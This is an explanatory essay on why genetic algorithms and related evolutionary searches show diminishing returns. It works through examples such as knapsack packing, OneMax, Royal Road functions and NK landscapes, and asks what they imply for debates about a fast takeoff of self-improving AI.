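# Why genetic algorithms slow down, and whether a general optimiser could keep improving

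## What genetic algorithms do, and what it means to say they slow down

A genetic algorithm is a computer search method that imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. When the candidates are themselves computer programs, the method is called genetic programming. People who run these searches usually see quick gains at first and slower ones later. Some writers on artificial intelligence take this as a reason to doubt that an AI able to improve its own design would race far ahead of human abilities.

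The argument appears in brief in the comments under *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, apparently from 2011. According to this argument, experience with genetic algorithms and genetic programming suggests that performance improves at a falling rate, with small gains arriving less and less often. A search only occasionally finds a whole new region to exploit. Anyone who wants to show that a "hard takeoff" is possible even in principle must therefore demonstrate "an optimizer which doesn't run out of steam, and in fact does the opposite".

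The passage on genetic algorithms is most likely Bob Mottram's, but copies of the thread no longer mark where the commenter's quotation of him begins and ends. The commenter first compares progress in AI to progress in data compression, where easy gains come first and diminishing returns follow, and then introduces Mottram as "making much the same point". The passage also uses compression in its argument, which suggests that it belongs to the quotation. LessWrong's own copy of the thread gives the commenter's compression argument without the passage, which is consistent with that reading. The commenter is probably Tim Tyler, who kept a website on machine intelligence, since one comment in the thread links to an essay there as the commenter's own. The date is based on a mention of a 2011 conference, and Mottram may have written his statement earlier.

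The argument draws an inference from the observation that existing optimisers slow down, and the two need different evidence. For the observation, Mottram appeals to experience and gives no measurements. Others were also disappointed with the method. Toffoli, in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, recalls the manifesto that the computer scientist John Holland issued for it in the early 1970s and concludes that genetic algorithms ended up with only a modest role as a design tool. *Intelligent design vs random mutations*, an essay on Tyler's site, calls the dream of evolutionary optimisation a miserable failure. But both verdicts concern how useful the method turned out to be, not the shape of its improvement curve.

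The inference is that a self-improving AI would slow down too, unless someone shows otherwise. It depends on Mottram's stated premise that improving intelligence is like optimising a set of algorithms to do the same work with less computation, approaching maximum compression. That premise implies a limit, because a file or a program can shrink only so far. One reply in the thread asked how confident anybody could be that AI needed only hard work on known problems, with no key insights left to find.

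People were arguing over the inference well before 2011. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, one writer said that smarter creatures are better at carrying out any given improvement but try the easy big wins first, so the two effects offset each other. The reply was that this experience concerns one thing optimising another, and a system optimising itself could follow a very different path. Hall (2007) reports in *Self-improving AI* that, after half a century of failed attempts to build a machine that learns and improves itself indefinitely, belief in such a machine had come to be called the "bootstrap fallacy".

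"Takeoff" in these debates means the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast (or hard) takeoff takes days to months, and a slow (or soft) one takes years to decades. In their collected debate, Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues also use "foom" for AIs that very quickly improve their own capabilities.

The start and end of a takeoff are hard to define. Tyler, in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, expects the first self-improving system to be something like a company, and asks whether Google's takeoff should then be dated from 1996. *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book about superintelligence, raises a related doubt about a sudden jump, because developers will probably have used up the easy improvements on the way to human level. Tyler also doubts a sudden jump but still expects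 extremely rapid progress. He thinks diminishing returns will eventually come from physical limits, which are far away for now.

### One generation, step by step

Suppose a bag can hold 10 kilograms, and we can choose from five items. Items A to E weigh 6, 5, 5, 3 and 2 kilograms and are worth 10, 8, 8, 4 and 1 euros. A candidate solution is a string of five bits, one for each item in order, where 1 means "pack it" and 0 means "leave it". The string 00110 packs C and D. A candidate's fitness, the score the search uses to rank it, is the total value of the packed items, or zero if they weigh more than 10 kilograms.

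The algorithm starts with four random strings.

| String | Items packed | Weight (kg) | Fitness | Chance of selection at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10000 | A | 6 | 10 | 32% |
| 01001 | B, E | 7 | 9 | 29% |
| 00110 | C, D | 8 | 12 | 39% |
| 11000 | A, B | 11 | 0 | 0% |

1. **Evaluation.** The algorithm computes the fitness of every string. In real applications this step usually takes most of the computing time, since it may mean simulating an aircraft wing or running a program on hundreds of test cases.
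2. **Selection.** It draws four parents at random, with chances in proportion to fitness, and may draw the same string more than once. Say it draws 00110 twice and 10000 and 01001 once each. The overweight string leaves no offspring.
3. **Crossover.** It pairs the parents, cuts both members of a pair at the same random point and swaps the tails. Cutting 00110 and 10000 after the third bit gives 00100 and 10010. Cutting 00110 and 01001 at the same place gives 00101 and 01010.
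4. **Mutation.** It flips each bit with a small probability. Say one flip occurs, in the last bit of 01010, which becomes 01011.

The new population is 00100, 10010, 00101 and 01011, with fitnesses 8, 14, 9 and 13. The average has risen from 7.75 to 11 and the best from 12 to 14. The algorithm then repeats the cycle from the evaluation step. Many versions also carry the best string over unchanged, so the best fitness in the population never falls.

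Genetic programming uses the same loop, but the candidates are programs, often written as trees of operations. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another. For example, replacing the 3 in (x × x) + 3 with the branch (x − 1) from another program gives a program that computes x² + x − 1. Mutation replaces a branch with a random one. To evaluate a candidate, the algorithm runs it and compares its outputs with the desired ones.

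Programs can grow, so there is no fixed list of candidates like the 32 that five bits allow. The effect of a small edit to a program can also range from nothing (adding zero) to breaking the whole computation, whereas flipping a bit in the packing problem always adds or removes one item.

### Landscapes, local optima and plateaus

Researchers describe the difficulty of a search in terms of a fitness landscape, which consists of the fitness of every possible candidate and a rule for which candidates are one change apart. For bit strings, two candidates are usually one change apart if they differ in a single bit. *1990 natural solutions give their best* (2007) compares the searcher to a hill-walker lost in the dark and looking for a lake, who can feel only the slope underfoot. Altitude represents cost in this comparison, so the walker wants the deepest valley. When altitude represents fitness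 instead, the search climbs.

In the packing problem, all five single flips improve the fitness of the empty bag, 00000. If the search packs C, reaching 8, three of the five flips still help. If it then adds D, reaching 12, only adding E helps, which brings the total to 13. After that, no flip helps. The gains shrank from 8 to 4 to 1 as the number of helpful flips fell from five to none. This is a small example of Mottram's observation, and it occurs without any defect in the algorithm, because a better packing leaves fewer ways to improve it.

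The walk ended at 00111, which is a local optimum, meaning that no single allowed change improves it, though better candidates may exist. Here the best packing is 01100, items B and C, worth 16. The walk would have reached it in two steps if it had added B instead of D after adding C.

A population offers some protection against such traps as long as its members differ. The second generation above contains 01011 and 00100. Neither is a good packing, but if crossover cuts them after the second bit, one child is 01100, the best packing. If selection instead favours 10010, the fittest string at 14, so strongly that all four members are copies of it after a few generations, crossover can only produce the same string again. No single flip improves 10010, and the best packing is four flips away. If mutation flips each bit with probability one fifth, it makes exactly those four flips in about one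 in 780 offspring, compared with one in 12 for any particular single flip. Losing variety before the search has found the best region is called premature convergence.

An outside observer sees only the record of best fitness against effort. A plateau is a stretch in which this record does not rise. A local optimum can cause a plateau, but so can bad luck when improving changes are rare, or a wide region of equally fit candidates across which the population drifts. The record alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

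"Run out of steam" could mean either slowdown or stagnation. A search slows down when it gains less improvement per unit of effort, measured by the number of candidates evaluated or the computation used to evaluate them. It stagnates when it stops improving for as long as anyone can practicably run it. Mottram's evidence is about slowdown, and a slowing search may or may not stagnate.

### Three curves that slow down

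Three formulas cover most of what people mean by diminishing returns. In each, w is fitness, t is search effort, and the other letters are positive constants that set the scale.

- **The bounded hyperbola**, w = 1 + at/(t + b), starts at 1 and approaches 1 + a without ever reaching it. The constant b is the effort at which the search has made half of all the gains it will ever make.
- **The power law**, w = (1 + bt)^a with a below 1, also starts at 1 and has no ceiling. Once t is large, each tenfold increase in effort multiplies fitness by the same factor, 10^a.
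- **The logarithm**, w = c ln(1 + bt), starts at 0 and has no ceiling either. Once t is large, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount, about 2.3c.

Biologists have fitted both the hyperbola and the power law to the fitness of evolving bacteria, and it takes a long record to tell the two curves apart. An example with made-up constants shows why. In it, the hyperbola has a = 1 and b = 100, the power law has a = 0.1 and b = 1, and the logarithm has c = 0.3 and b = 1.

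| Search effort t | Hyperbola | Power law | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 1.99 | 2.51 | 2.76 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 3.98 | 4.14 |
| 1 billion | 2.00 | 7.94 | 6.22 |

All three slow down. The logarithm gains 0.69 as effort rises from 100 to 1,000, and then needs ten times as much additional effort to gain another 0.69. At an effort of 1,000, the three values are within about a tenth of one another, so an observer with slightly noisy data could not tell which search was nearly finished. By an effort of a million, the hyperbola has long been stuck just under 2, while the other two values have doubled.

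Even if fitness has no mathematical ceiling, a search can stagnate in practice. To reach a fitness of 10, this power law needs 10 billion evaluations and this logarithm needs about 300 trillion. If a search following the logarithm is limited to a million evaluations, it will stop at a fitness of about 4, and its users may reasonably call that stagnation.

### The scale and the axis

How fast a search appears to improve depends on the units of its score. Suppose a classifier's accuracy rises from 90% to 99% in one year and from 99% to 99.9% in the next. Measured in percentage points, the gains are 9 and then 0.9, so progress slows sharply as it nears a ceiling of 100%. Measured as the average number of cases per error, the score goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, so progress accelerates and has no ceiling. Both scales are valid, and the choice between them depends on what the score is for. Someone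 sorting holiday photos may care about percentage points, while an aircraft maker would more naturally count flights per failure.

A local optimum remains a local optimum and a plateau remains flat under any such rescaling, as long as the new scale ranks candidates in the same order. So whether a search has stopped improving doesn't depend on the scale, but saying that it is slowing down always assumes a choice of units.

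The choice of horizontal axis matters as much. Suppose fitness follows the logarithm in the table, but the number of evaluations per year doubles every year because computers get cheaper. The curve flattens when plotted against total evaluations, but against calendar time it soon becomes nearly straight, rising by about 0.2 a year. The power law becomes exponential growth over time, doubling roughly every ten years. The hyperbola still levels off just under 2, but sooner. Increasing the number of evaluations per year can therefore cancel a slowdown only if the curve has no upper limit.

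When candidates in genetic programming get longer and take more time to run, a search that gains steadily per candidate evaluated can slow down per hour of computing. A self-improving AI might counteract such a slowdown, since each improvement could let it put more effort, or more effective effort, into the next. The case for a fast takeoff depends on whether that feedback would outweigh the falling returns.

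## Counting ones and the Royal Road: slowdowns that can be calculated

On a few artificial problems, mathematicians can calculate how quickly an evolutionary search slows down and identify the cause. The simplest of these problems is OneMax. A candidate is a string of n bits, and its fitness is the number of ones in it, so the best string is all ones. The algorithm receives only the score of each string it tries, not the rule for computing it.

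Theorists often study OneMax with the (1+1) EA, an evolutionary algorithm with one parent and one child. At each step it copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent with this child if the child is at least as fit. It uses no crossover, and each step takes one evaluation.

Suppose k zeros remain. The simplest way to improve is to flip one of them and leave every other bit alone. A particular zero flips with probability 1/n, and the other n − 1 bits all stay the same with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is close to 1/e, about 0.37, unless n is very small. With k zeros, the chance of an improvement is therefore about k/(en), and the expected wait is about en/k evaluations. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) uses this estimate in its proof. Adding up the waits from n zeros down to one gives en(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), or roughly en ln n.

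A random string of 100 bits has about 50 zeros. The formula gives a wait of about 5 evaluations for the first improvement, 27 when ten zeros remain, and 272 for the last one. Going from 50 zeros to ten takes about 430 evaluations, and removing the last ten takes about 800. These figures somewhat overstate the early waits, because a child can also improve by flipping several zeros at once. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a more exact formula, en ln n − 1.89n plus small terms, which puts the average for the whole run at about 1,070 evaluations.

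OneMax has no local optimum, since flipping any zero always helps. The search slows down only because fewer zeros remain, so a random change is less likely to flip one. Better algorithms shorten the waits but don't change this pattern. About 37% of the children in the (1+1) EA are exact copies of the parent. Always flipping exactly one bit avoids these copies and cuts the wait from en/k to n/k, but the last improvement still takes 50 times as long as the first.

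Tuning the mutation rate doesn't help either. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) shows that 1/n is already the best choice for the (1+1) EA when n is large. *Standard Steady State Genetic Algorithms Can Hillclimb Faster than Mutation-only Evolutionary Algorithms* (2017) cites a more general limit. Any mutation-only algorithm that treats all positions and both bit values alike needs at least on the order of n log n evaluations to solve OneMax. Mottram's observation is therefore a theorem for this class of algorithms, but only on a problem with a fixed list of n possible errors. It doesn't carry over to a task where new things to improve keep turning up.

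### LeadingOnes: a harder problem with less slowdown

LeadingOnes uses the same strings but scores only the unbroken run of ones at the left end. The string 11101111 has fitness 3, because ones after the first zero don't count. To improve a string with i leading ones, the algorithm must flip the first zero and none of the ones before it. With mutation rate p, this has probability p(1 − p)^i. At p = 1/n, the probability falls from 1/n at the start to about 1/(en) at the end, so the expected wait for an improvement grows by a factor of less than three.

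The table compares the two problems for 100 bits. For LeadingOnes, "correct" means part of the leading run.

| Bits correct so far | OneMax: evaluations until next improvement | LeadingOnes: evaluations until next improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 165 |
| 75 | 11 | 213 |
| 90 | 27 | 247 |
| 99 | 272 | 270 |

In the last row, both searches can improve only by flipping the single remaining zero. The figures differ only because the second factor is rounded to 1/e in the OneMax column. At every earlier stage, OneMax has many useful flips, while LeadingOnes has only one.

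An improvement on LeadingOnes can gain more than one bit. The bits after the first zero have had no effect on selection, so each is equally likely to be a one or a zero. Flipping the first zero therefore adds one bit to the run about half the time and more the other half, for an average of about two bits. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) derives the exact expected time, which is half the sum of the waits at all levels. At p = 1/n this comes to about 0.86n², or 8,600 evaluations for 100 bits. Raising the mutation rate to 1.59/n lowers the total to about 0.77n², and *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) reports a further saving of 12% from a rate that varies with fitness.

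So the search that hardly slows down takes eight times as long as the one that slows down fiftyfold. How sharply an improvement curve bends is a poor guide to how hard the problem is. The OneMax curve bends so sharply mainly because its early gains come so quickly.

### Halving the error

On OneMax, each evaluation removes on average a fraction 1/(en) of the remaining zeros. With 100 bits, the number of zeros therefore halves about every 190 evaluations, until so few remain that chance dominates. A plot of the ones gained flattens over time, while a plot of the logarithm of the number of zeros is nearly a straight line.

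When candidates consist of continuous numbers, the halving can go on indefinitely. An evolution strategy is an evolutionary algorithm for such problems, and its simplest version again has one parent and one child. Mutation moves the parent a random distance in a random direction. A standard test is the quadratic bowl, where the score to be minimised is the squared distance from the lowest point.

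If the typical step stayed the same size, the search would become very slow near the bottom, because almost every step would overshoot. The one-fifth success rule prevents this by lengthening the steps when more than about a fifth of recent children improve on their parents, and shortening them when fewer do. Rechenberg, Devroye, and Schumer and Steiglitz introduced versions of this method independently, according to *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013). With the rule, a search that is half as far from the bottom takes steps about half as long and has about the same chance of success.

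The result is linear convergence. *Convergence Rate of the (1+1)-Evolution Strategy with Success-Based Step-Size Adaptation* (2021) defines this as the logarithm of the distance to the optimum falling at a constant average rate. Suppose the distance starts at 1,000 and halves every 100 evaluations. The first hundred evaluations reduce it by 500 and the tenth hundred by only about one, yet the search keeps adding a correct decimal place about every 330 evaluations for as long as the computer can represent the numbers.

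This algorithm also adjusts one of its own settings as it runs, so it is a very modest example of an optimiser improving its own search. On the logarithmic scale, the adjustment keeps progress from slowing down but does not make it speed up. Earlier studies cited in the same paper suggest that the method converges at the same rate on a broad class of functions.

### The Royal Road

OneMax rewards every correct bit. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, by Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, proposed a different kind of test, intended to isolate the features of a landscape that matter most to a genetic algorithm. Holland had suggested that these algorithms work by finding short, useful pieces of a solution and using crossover to combine them into longer ones, an idea called the building-block hypothesis. The Royal Road functions have such pieces built in.

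The function R1 divides a string of 64 bits into eight blocks of eight. Each block of all ones earns 8 points, so the maximum is 64. A block with seven ones and a zero earns nothing. The designers expected crossover to quickly combine completed blocks from different parents, and hill climbers, which change a single string step by step, to do badly.

*When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, by Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, however, reports an experiment in which a random-mutation hill climber needed fewer evaluations than the genetic algorithm. The hill climber flips one randomly chosen bit at a time and keeps the result unless fitness falls. Over 200 runs, it needed 6,179 evaluations on average to find the best string, while the genetic algorithm needed 61,334.

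Two other hill climbers did not find the best string within 256,000 evaluations. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest attribute the difference to which changes each climber accepted. The two that failed accepted only changes that raised fitness, and they restarted from a new random string when no single flip did. The successful climber also accepted changes that left fitness the same, so it could wander across a plateau, turning zeros into ones and back, until it happened to complete a block.

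The genetic algorithm was slow at least partly because of hitchhiking. When one string completes a block, its high fitness causes copies of it to spread through the population, along with any zeros in its unfinished blocks. Soon most of the population has the same zeros in the same places, and crossover between two such strings can't remove them. Positions close to the completed block are affected most, because a single cut is less likely to separate them from it.

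Mitchell and colleagues also calculated how long the random-mutation climber should take. Completing one block on its own takes about 301 evaluations, somewhat more than the 256 possible arrangements of eight bits. As more blocks are completed, more flips are wasted on finished blocks. The estimated wait grows from 301 evaluations for the first block to about 2,410 for the eighth, for a total of 6,549, close to the measured average. The sum has the same form as the one for OneMax, with blocks in place of bits.

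They also analysed an idealised genetic algorithm that starts with a list of the blocks it must find. It draws a fresh random string at every step, saves any missing block the string contains, and instantly combines it with those already saved. With N blocks of K bits, this takes about 2^K ln N evaluations, compared with about 2^K N ln N for the hill climber. For R1, the idealised method takes about 700 evaluations.

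Even this method slows down. The expected wait for the next block rises from about 32 evaluations when all eight blocks are missing to 256 when only one is, the same eightfold increase as for the hill climber. Perfect crossover would speed up the whole search by a factor of about N, but it would not change the shape of the improvement curve.

A real genetic algorithm can only approximate the ideal one, whose requirements conflict. Selection must be strong enough to preserve completed blocks but slow enough to limit hitchhiking, and the mutation that maintains variety also breaks completed blocks. Mitchell and colleagues tried to balance these requirements better with another function, R4, which has 16 blocks in a 128-bit string. The first level requires one completed block, the second a particular pair, and the third a particular group of four. Each new level raises fitness by a small fixed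 amount. In 37 runs, the genetic algorithm reached the second and third levels much faster than the hill climber, and it reached the third about twice as often. Neither completed a group of eight within a million evaluations.

### Plateaus without traps

Runs on Royal Road functions often show long periods of constant fitness broken by sudden jumps. *Finite Populations Induce Metastability in Evolutionary Search* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Mitchell, 1996) called the periods "fitness epochs" and the jumps "innovations". The whole pattern is called epochal evolution.

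*The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* (Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, 1999) gives an example in which each string has three blocks of ten bits and its fitness is the number of completed blocks. Of the roughly 1.07 billion possible strings, about 3.14 million have fitness 1, only 3,069 have fitness 2, and one has fitness 3. A population of 250 strings found its first completed block around generation 20, its second around generation 60 and its third around generation 170.

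The strings kept changing throughout these plateaus. Most mutations in an unfinished block don't change fitness, so the population drifts through a large set of equally fit strings until one of them is a single mutation away from completing the block. Biologists call this neutral drift. *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* treats drift and being stuck on a local optimum as separate causes of a plateau. On rugged landscapes, where interactions between genes make improvements rarer, a search may encounter many local optima. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen argue that crossing a barrier of lower fitness usually takes much longer than escaping by drift.

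The plateaus depend on the population being finite, as van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998) show in their analysis of a mutation-only genetic algorithm. A population of 250 contains only whole strings, so if the expected number of better strings per generation is far below one, usually none appears. A population larger than the number of possible strings would have no plateaus, because it would almost certainly contain the best string from the start. For 64-bit strings, though, this would require more than 18 billion billion members and amount to trying every possible string.

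van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1998), in *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, calculated the waiting times for a variant called the Royal Staircase, in which the blocks count only if the algorithm completes them from left to right. Their algorithm uses mutation and fitness-proportionate selection, without crossover and without any guarantee that the best string survives. The expected number of generations on a plateau is approximately

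1 / (M × F × P × S).

M is the population size, F is the share of the population with the current best fitness, P is the chance that mutation completes the next block in a given string, and S is the chance that the improved string's descendants take over the population. With mutation rate q and block length K, P is (1 − (1 − q)^K)/(2^K − 1). The numerator is the chance that at least one bit in the block flips, and the denominator is the number of other arrangements the block could take.

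**Block length** has the largest effect. At a mutation rate of 0.005, about one child in 6,500 completes a block of eight bits, compared with about one in 850,000 for a block of 16 bits.

Doubling the **population size** M halves the number of generations spent on a plateau, but each generation then needs twice as many evaluations. The expected search effort therefore stays the same, at least at low mutation rates, where the experimental results match this prediction.

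A higher **mutation rate** makes a string more likely to complete the next block, but it also breaks completed blocks more often, which lowers both F and S. The best rate falls during the run as completed blocks accumulate.

For eight blocks of eight bits and a mutation rate of 0.005, the formula gives about 7,700 evaluations for the first plateau and 80,000 for the seventh. Each stage has exactly one block to complete, so the slowdown can't come from having fewer errors left to fix. It comes partly from F, which falls from 100% to about 46% as copying errors break more of the finished blocks, but more from S, which falls from 84% to 18%. Going from fitness 1 to 2 doubles a string's expected number of offspring, while going from 7 to 8 raises it by only a seventh, so most strings that achieve the later improvement die out before spreading. A different selection rule could avoid some of this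 loss.

The theory underestimates the total effort. Its predicted waits for this setting add up to about 260,000 evaluations, but the follow-up paper, also titled *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, reports an average of 530,000 over 500 runs, with a standard deviation of 210,000. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield attribute such gaps to how closely related the strings in the population are. If one string's next block is far from complete, the same is probably true of its close relatives, so the population explores less than its size suggests.

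### What crossover can speed up

Crossover helps most when two parents are both good but have different faults. Theorists often demonstrate this with the Jump function, which resembles OneMax except that fitness drops just before the optimum. In a 100-bit version with a gap of three, the search progresses easily until three zeros remain. Strings with one or two zeros score worse than strings with three, so mutation must flip all three at once, which happens in about one child in 2.7 million. If two parents have their three zeros in different places, and crossover chooses each bit from either parent at random, the child receives a one in all six positions where they differ with probability 1/64.

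Such parents are hard to keep in the population, because selection tends to fill it with near-copies. Some proofs get round this only under unusual conditions. *Lasting Diversity and Superior Runtime Guarantees for the (μ+1) Genetic Algorithm* (2023) describes one proof that assumes crossover is so rare that a long series of favourable mutations can first create the necessary variety, and another that uses a form of crossover in which parents exchange exactly one component.

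On OneMax the proven gains are smaller, because mutation alone already works well. Sudholt showed that certain genetic algorithms with crossover solve it twice as fast as their mutation-only counterparts. *Standard Steady State Genetic Algorithms Can Hillclimb Faster than Mutation-only Evolutionary Algorithms* proves that ordinary versions, which replace one member at a time, also gain some speed without a special mechanism to maintain diversity, if the population is small relative to the string length.

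A specially designed method, the (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm, does better, and its advantage grows with n. It makes several heavily mutated children and crosses the best one with the parent to recover good bits that the mutation destroyed. *A Tight Runtime Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on OneMax* (2015) describes this as using crossover for repair, which allows a much higher mutation rate. An analysis by Kötzing, Sudholt and Theile suggests that, under ideal conditions, crossover could reduce the time on OneMax to the order of √n.

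On the Royal Staircase, by contrast, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield found that crossover made little difference. During a plateau, nearly every string descends from a recent ancestor that had the current best fitness but lacked the next block, so crossover mostly mixes close relatives that also lack that block. In their experiments, single-point crossover shortened the search slightly, but the variation between runs often hid the gain.

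Crossover also can't make up for a badly chosen selection rule. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) recounts proofs about the Simple GA, a textbook algorithm that chooses parents in proportion to fitness. Its running time on OneMax grows exponentially with the string length, and adding crossover doesn't change this if the population is fairly small. On long strings, it can't in practice raise the share of ones more than slightly above half. A string with 60 ones is less than 2% more likely to become a parent than a string with 59, and mutation destroys ones faster than such a weak preference can accumulate them. The Simple GA stagnates even though OneMax has no local optima to get stuck on and the (1+1) EA solves it easily.

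## NK landscapes: how interactions between genes make improvements rarer

On OneMax, the best value of one bit never depends on the others. Most design problems involve choices that depend on each other. For example, a larger engine may help an aircraft only if the wings are stronger too. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman devised the NK model to vary the amount of such dependence and see how it affects a search.

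A candidate in the model is a string of N bits, which stand for genes. Each bit contributes a number between 0 and 1, which depends on its own value and on the values of K other bits. Biologists call such interactions between genes epistasis. Each bit has its own table of random contributions, one for each of the 2^(K+1) possible combinations of these values. The fitness of a string is the average of its N contributions.

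In an example with N = 3 and K = 1, bit 1 depends on bit 2, bit 2 on bit 3, and bit 3 on bit 1. In the tables below, each column heading gives the bit's own value first and its partner's value second.

| Bit | Partner | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the string 110, bit 1 contributes 0.9 and bits 2 and 3 contribute 0.4 each, so the fitness is 1.7/3, or about 0.57. The same calculation gives the fitness of the other seven strings.

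| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Changing bit 1 from 0 to 1 lowers the fitness of 000 by 0.17 but raises that of 011 by 0.30. The landscape therefore has two local optima, 000 and 111. From 100, taking the larger immediate gain leads to 000, where the search gets stuck, while taking the smaller gain leads through 110 to 111. Every string one or two flips away from 000 is worse, so mutation can escape only by flipping all three bits at once.

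With K = 0, each bit has a best value regardless of the others, so the landscape has a single peak. Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, counted local optima on simulated landscapes with 16 bits. They found an average of 26 at K = 2, 184 at K = 4, 1,109 at K = 8 and 4,370 at K = 15, the highest K possible with 16 bits. They also ran walks on landscapes with 96 bits, starting from random strings and moving to a randomly chosen fitter neighbour until no neighbour was fitter.

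| K | Average steps to a local optimum | Average fitness there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 19 | 0.66 |
| 48 | 9 | 0.61 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.58 |

A little interaction helps, because larger tables contain more high numbers to choose from. Beyond that, settings that raise one bit's contribution are increasingly likely to lower those of others, so walks end sooner and at lower fitness. In these runs each bit's partners were its nearest neighbours in the string. When Kauffman and Weinberger chose the partners at random instead, walks at K = 8 took 35 steps rather than 28, so which bits interact matters somewhat, as well as how many. Nowak and Krug (2015) focus mainly on this choice of partners in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*.

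### The halving argument

At K = N − 1, every contribution depends on every bit, so flipping one bit replaces all N contributions with new random numbers. A string's fitness is therefore independent of its neighbours' fitness. A string is a local optimum if it is fitter than all N of its neighbours. Each of these N + 1 strings is equally likely to be the fittest, so the probability is 1/(N + 1), and the landscape has 2^N/(N + 1) local optima on average. For 16 bits, that is about 3,855. Kauffman and Weinberger could not explain why their simulations found more local optima than this.

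Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, worked out how a search slows down in this case. Let u be the share of all strings that are fitter than the current one. A random neighbour is fitter with probability u, so the search has to try about 1/u neighbours to find an improvement. The first fitter neighbour it finds is equally likely to rank anywhere among the fitter strings, so on average it ranks halfway between the current string and the top. A step of this average size halves u, which halves the expected number of fitter neighbours and doubles the wait for the next improvement.

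When a 1,000-bit string starts at middling rank, about 500 of its neighbours are fitter, so the first improvement takes about two tries to find. The second takes about four and the third about eight. After nine average steps, fewer than one fitter neighbour is left on average, and the walk usually ends. Starting from the worst string adds one step, for a total of about log₂ N steps, or ten for 1,000 bits.

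Kauffman and Levin point out that this estimate is too high because it treats every step as exactly average. Each step actually multiplies u by a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The effect of repeated multiplication depends on the average logarithm of that number, which is −1, so a typical step leaves 1/e of the fitter strings, about 37%, instead of half. The share falls to 1/N after about ln N steps, or seven for 1,000 bits. Kauffman and Weinberger cite later mathematical work for this rate of growth. Their 96-bit walks averaged 5.1 steps, which is closer to ln 96 (4.6) than to log₂ 96 (6.6).

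Choosing the best neighbour at every step makes the walk even shorter. Kauffman and Levin calculate that this greedy search takes fewer than two steps on average, because the best of N random strings is likely to be fitter than most of its own neighbours.

Progress on OneMax also slows, but each halving of the remaining errors takes about the same number of evaluations. On a fully random landscape, each halving of the share of better strings takes twice as many evaluations as the one before.

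### Long jumps

A search can try to escape local optima by changing many bits at once. On most landscapes, strings that differ in one bit have similar fitness, but the similarity fades as they differ in more bits, so a long enough jump is in effect a jump to a random string. Such a search can reach any string from any other, so no local optimum can trap it.

The search still slows down, because each successful jump again halves, on average, the chance u that a random string beats the current one. Kauffman and Levin conclude that the number of improvements after G generations is about log₂ G, plus one if the population is large. This gives about ten improvements in the first thousand generations and only ten more by the millionth. Their formula again ignores variation between steps. If a search draws one random string at a time, the expected number of record highs in G draws is about ln G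 + 0.58, or 7.5 in a thousand draws and 14.4 in a million.

Kauffman and Levin simulated networks of genes that switch one another on and off, changing half the connections in each generation. The number of improvements closely followed their formula. They also tested the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. With 100 cities and completely random rearrangements, the search found about 0.8 improvements per doubling of the number of generations. Their formula predicts 1, and the calculation based on record highs predicts 0.69.

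Shorter jumps worked better on the salesman problem because similar tours have similar lengths. Swapping one pair of cities at a time produced rapid gains that soon ended. Two or three swaps at a time kept finding improvements for longer, but four were slower and completely random rearrangements slower still. A search that has found a good region loses that advantage when it jumps far away. Kauffman and Levin expect a population with both small and large mutations to make its early gains by long jumps and then climb locally. After that, it takes longer and longer to find a jump that lands somewhere better. This resembles Mottram's description of a search that only occasionally finds a new region to exploit.

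### The complexity catastrophe

On fully random landscapes, the local optima that a search can reach get worse as N grows. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations, the average fitness of these optima falls from 0.66 for 8 bits to 0.60 for 48 and 0.58 for 96. The average over all strings is 0.5. Kauffman called this decline the complexity catastrophe.

This happens because fitness is the average of N contributions. A single random contribution has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the average has a standard deviation of 0.29/√N, or about 0.03 for 96 bits. A walk ends when u is around 1/N, roughly the top 1% of strings for 96 bits. The top 1% begins about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, at a fitness of 0.57. For 10,000 bits, the top 1/N of strings begins at only about 0.51. The best string does not seem to get worse as N grows, but the search has almost no chance of finding it.

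The cause is the number of interactions per bit, not the size of the problem. At K = 2, the walks end at an average fitness of 0.70 or 0.71 whether the string has 8 bits or 96. Kauffman and Weinberger infer that a system can gain parts and still be improved if each part interacts with few others. The catastrophe also depends on measuring fitness as an average per gene. If fitness were the total, the gap between the local optimum and a random string would keep growing with N, though more slowly than N.

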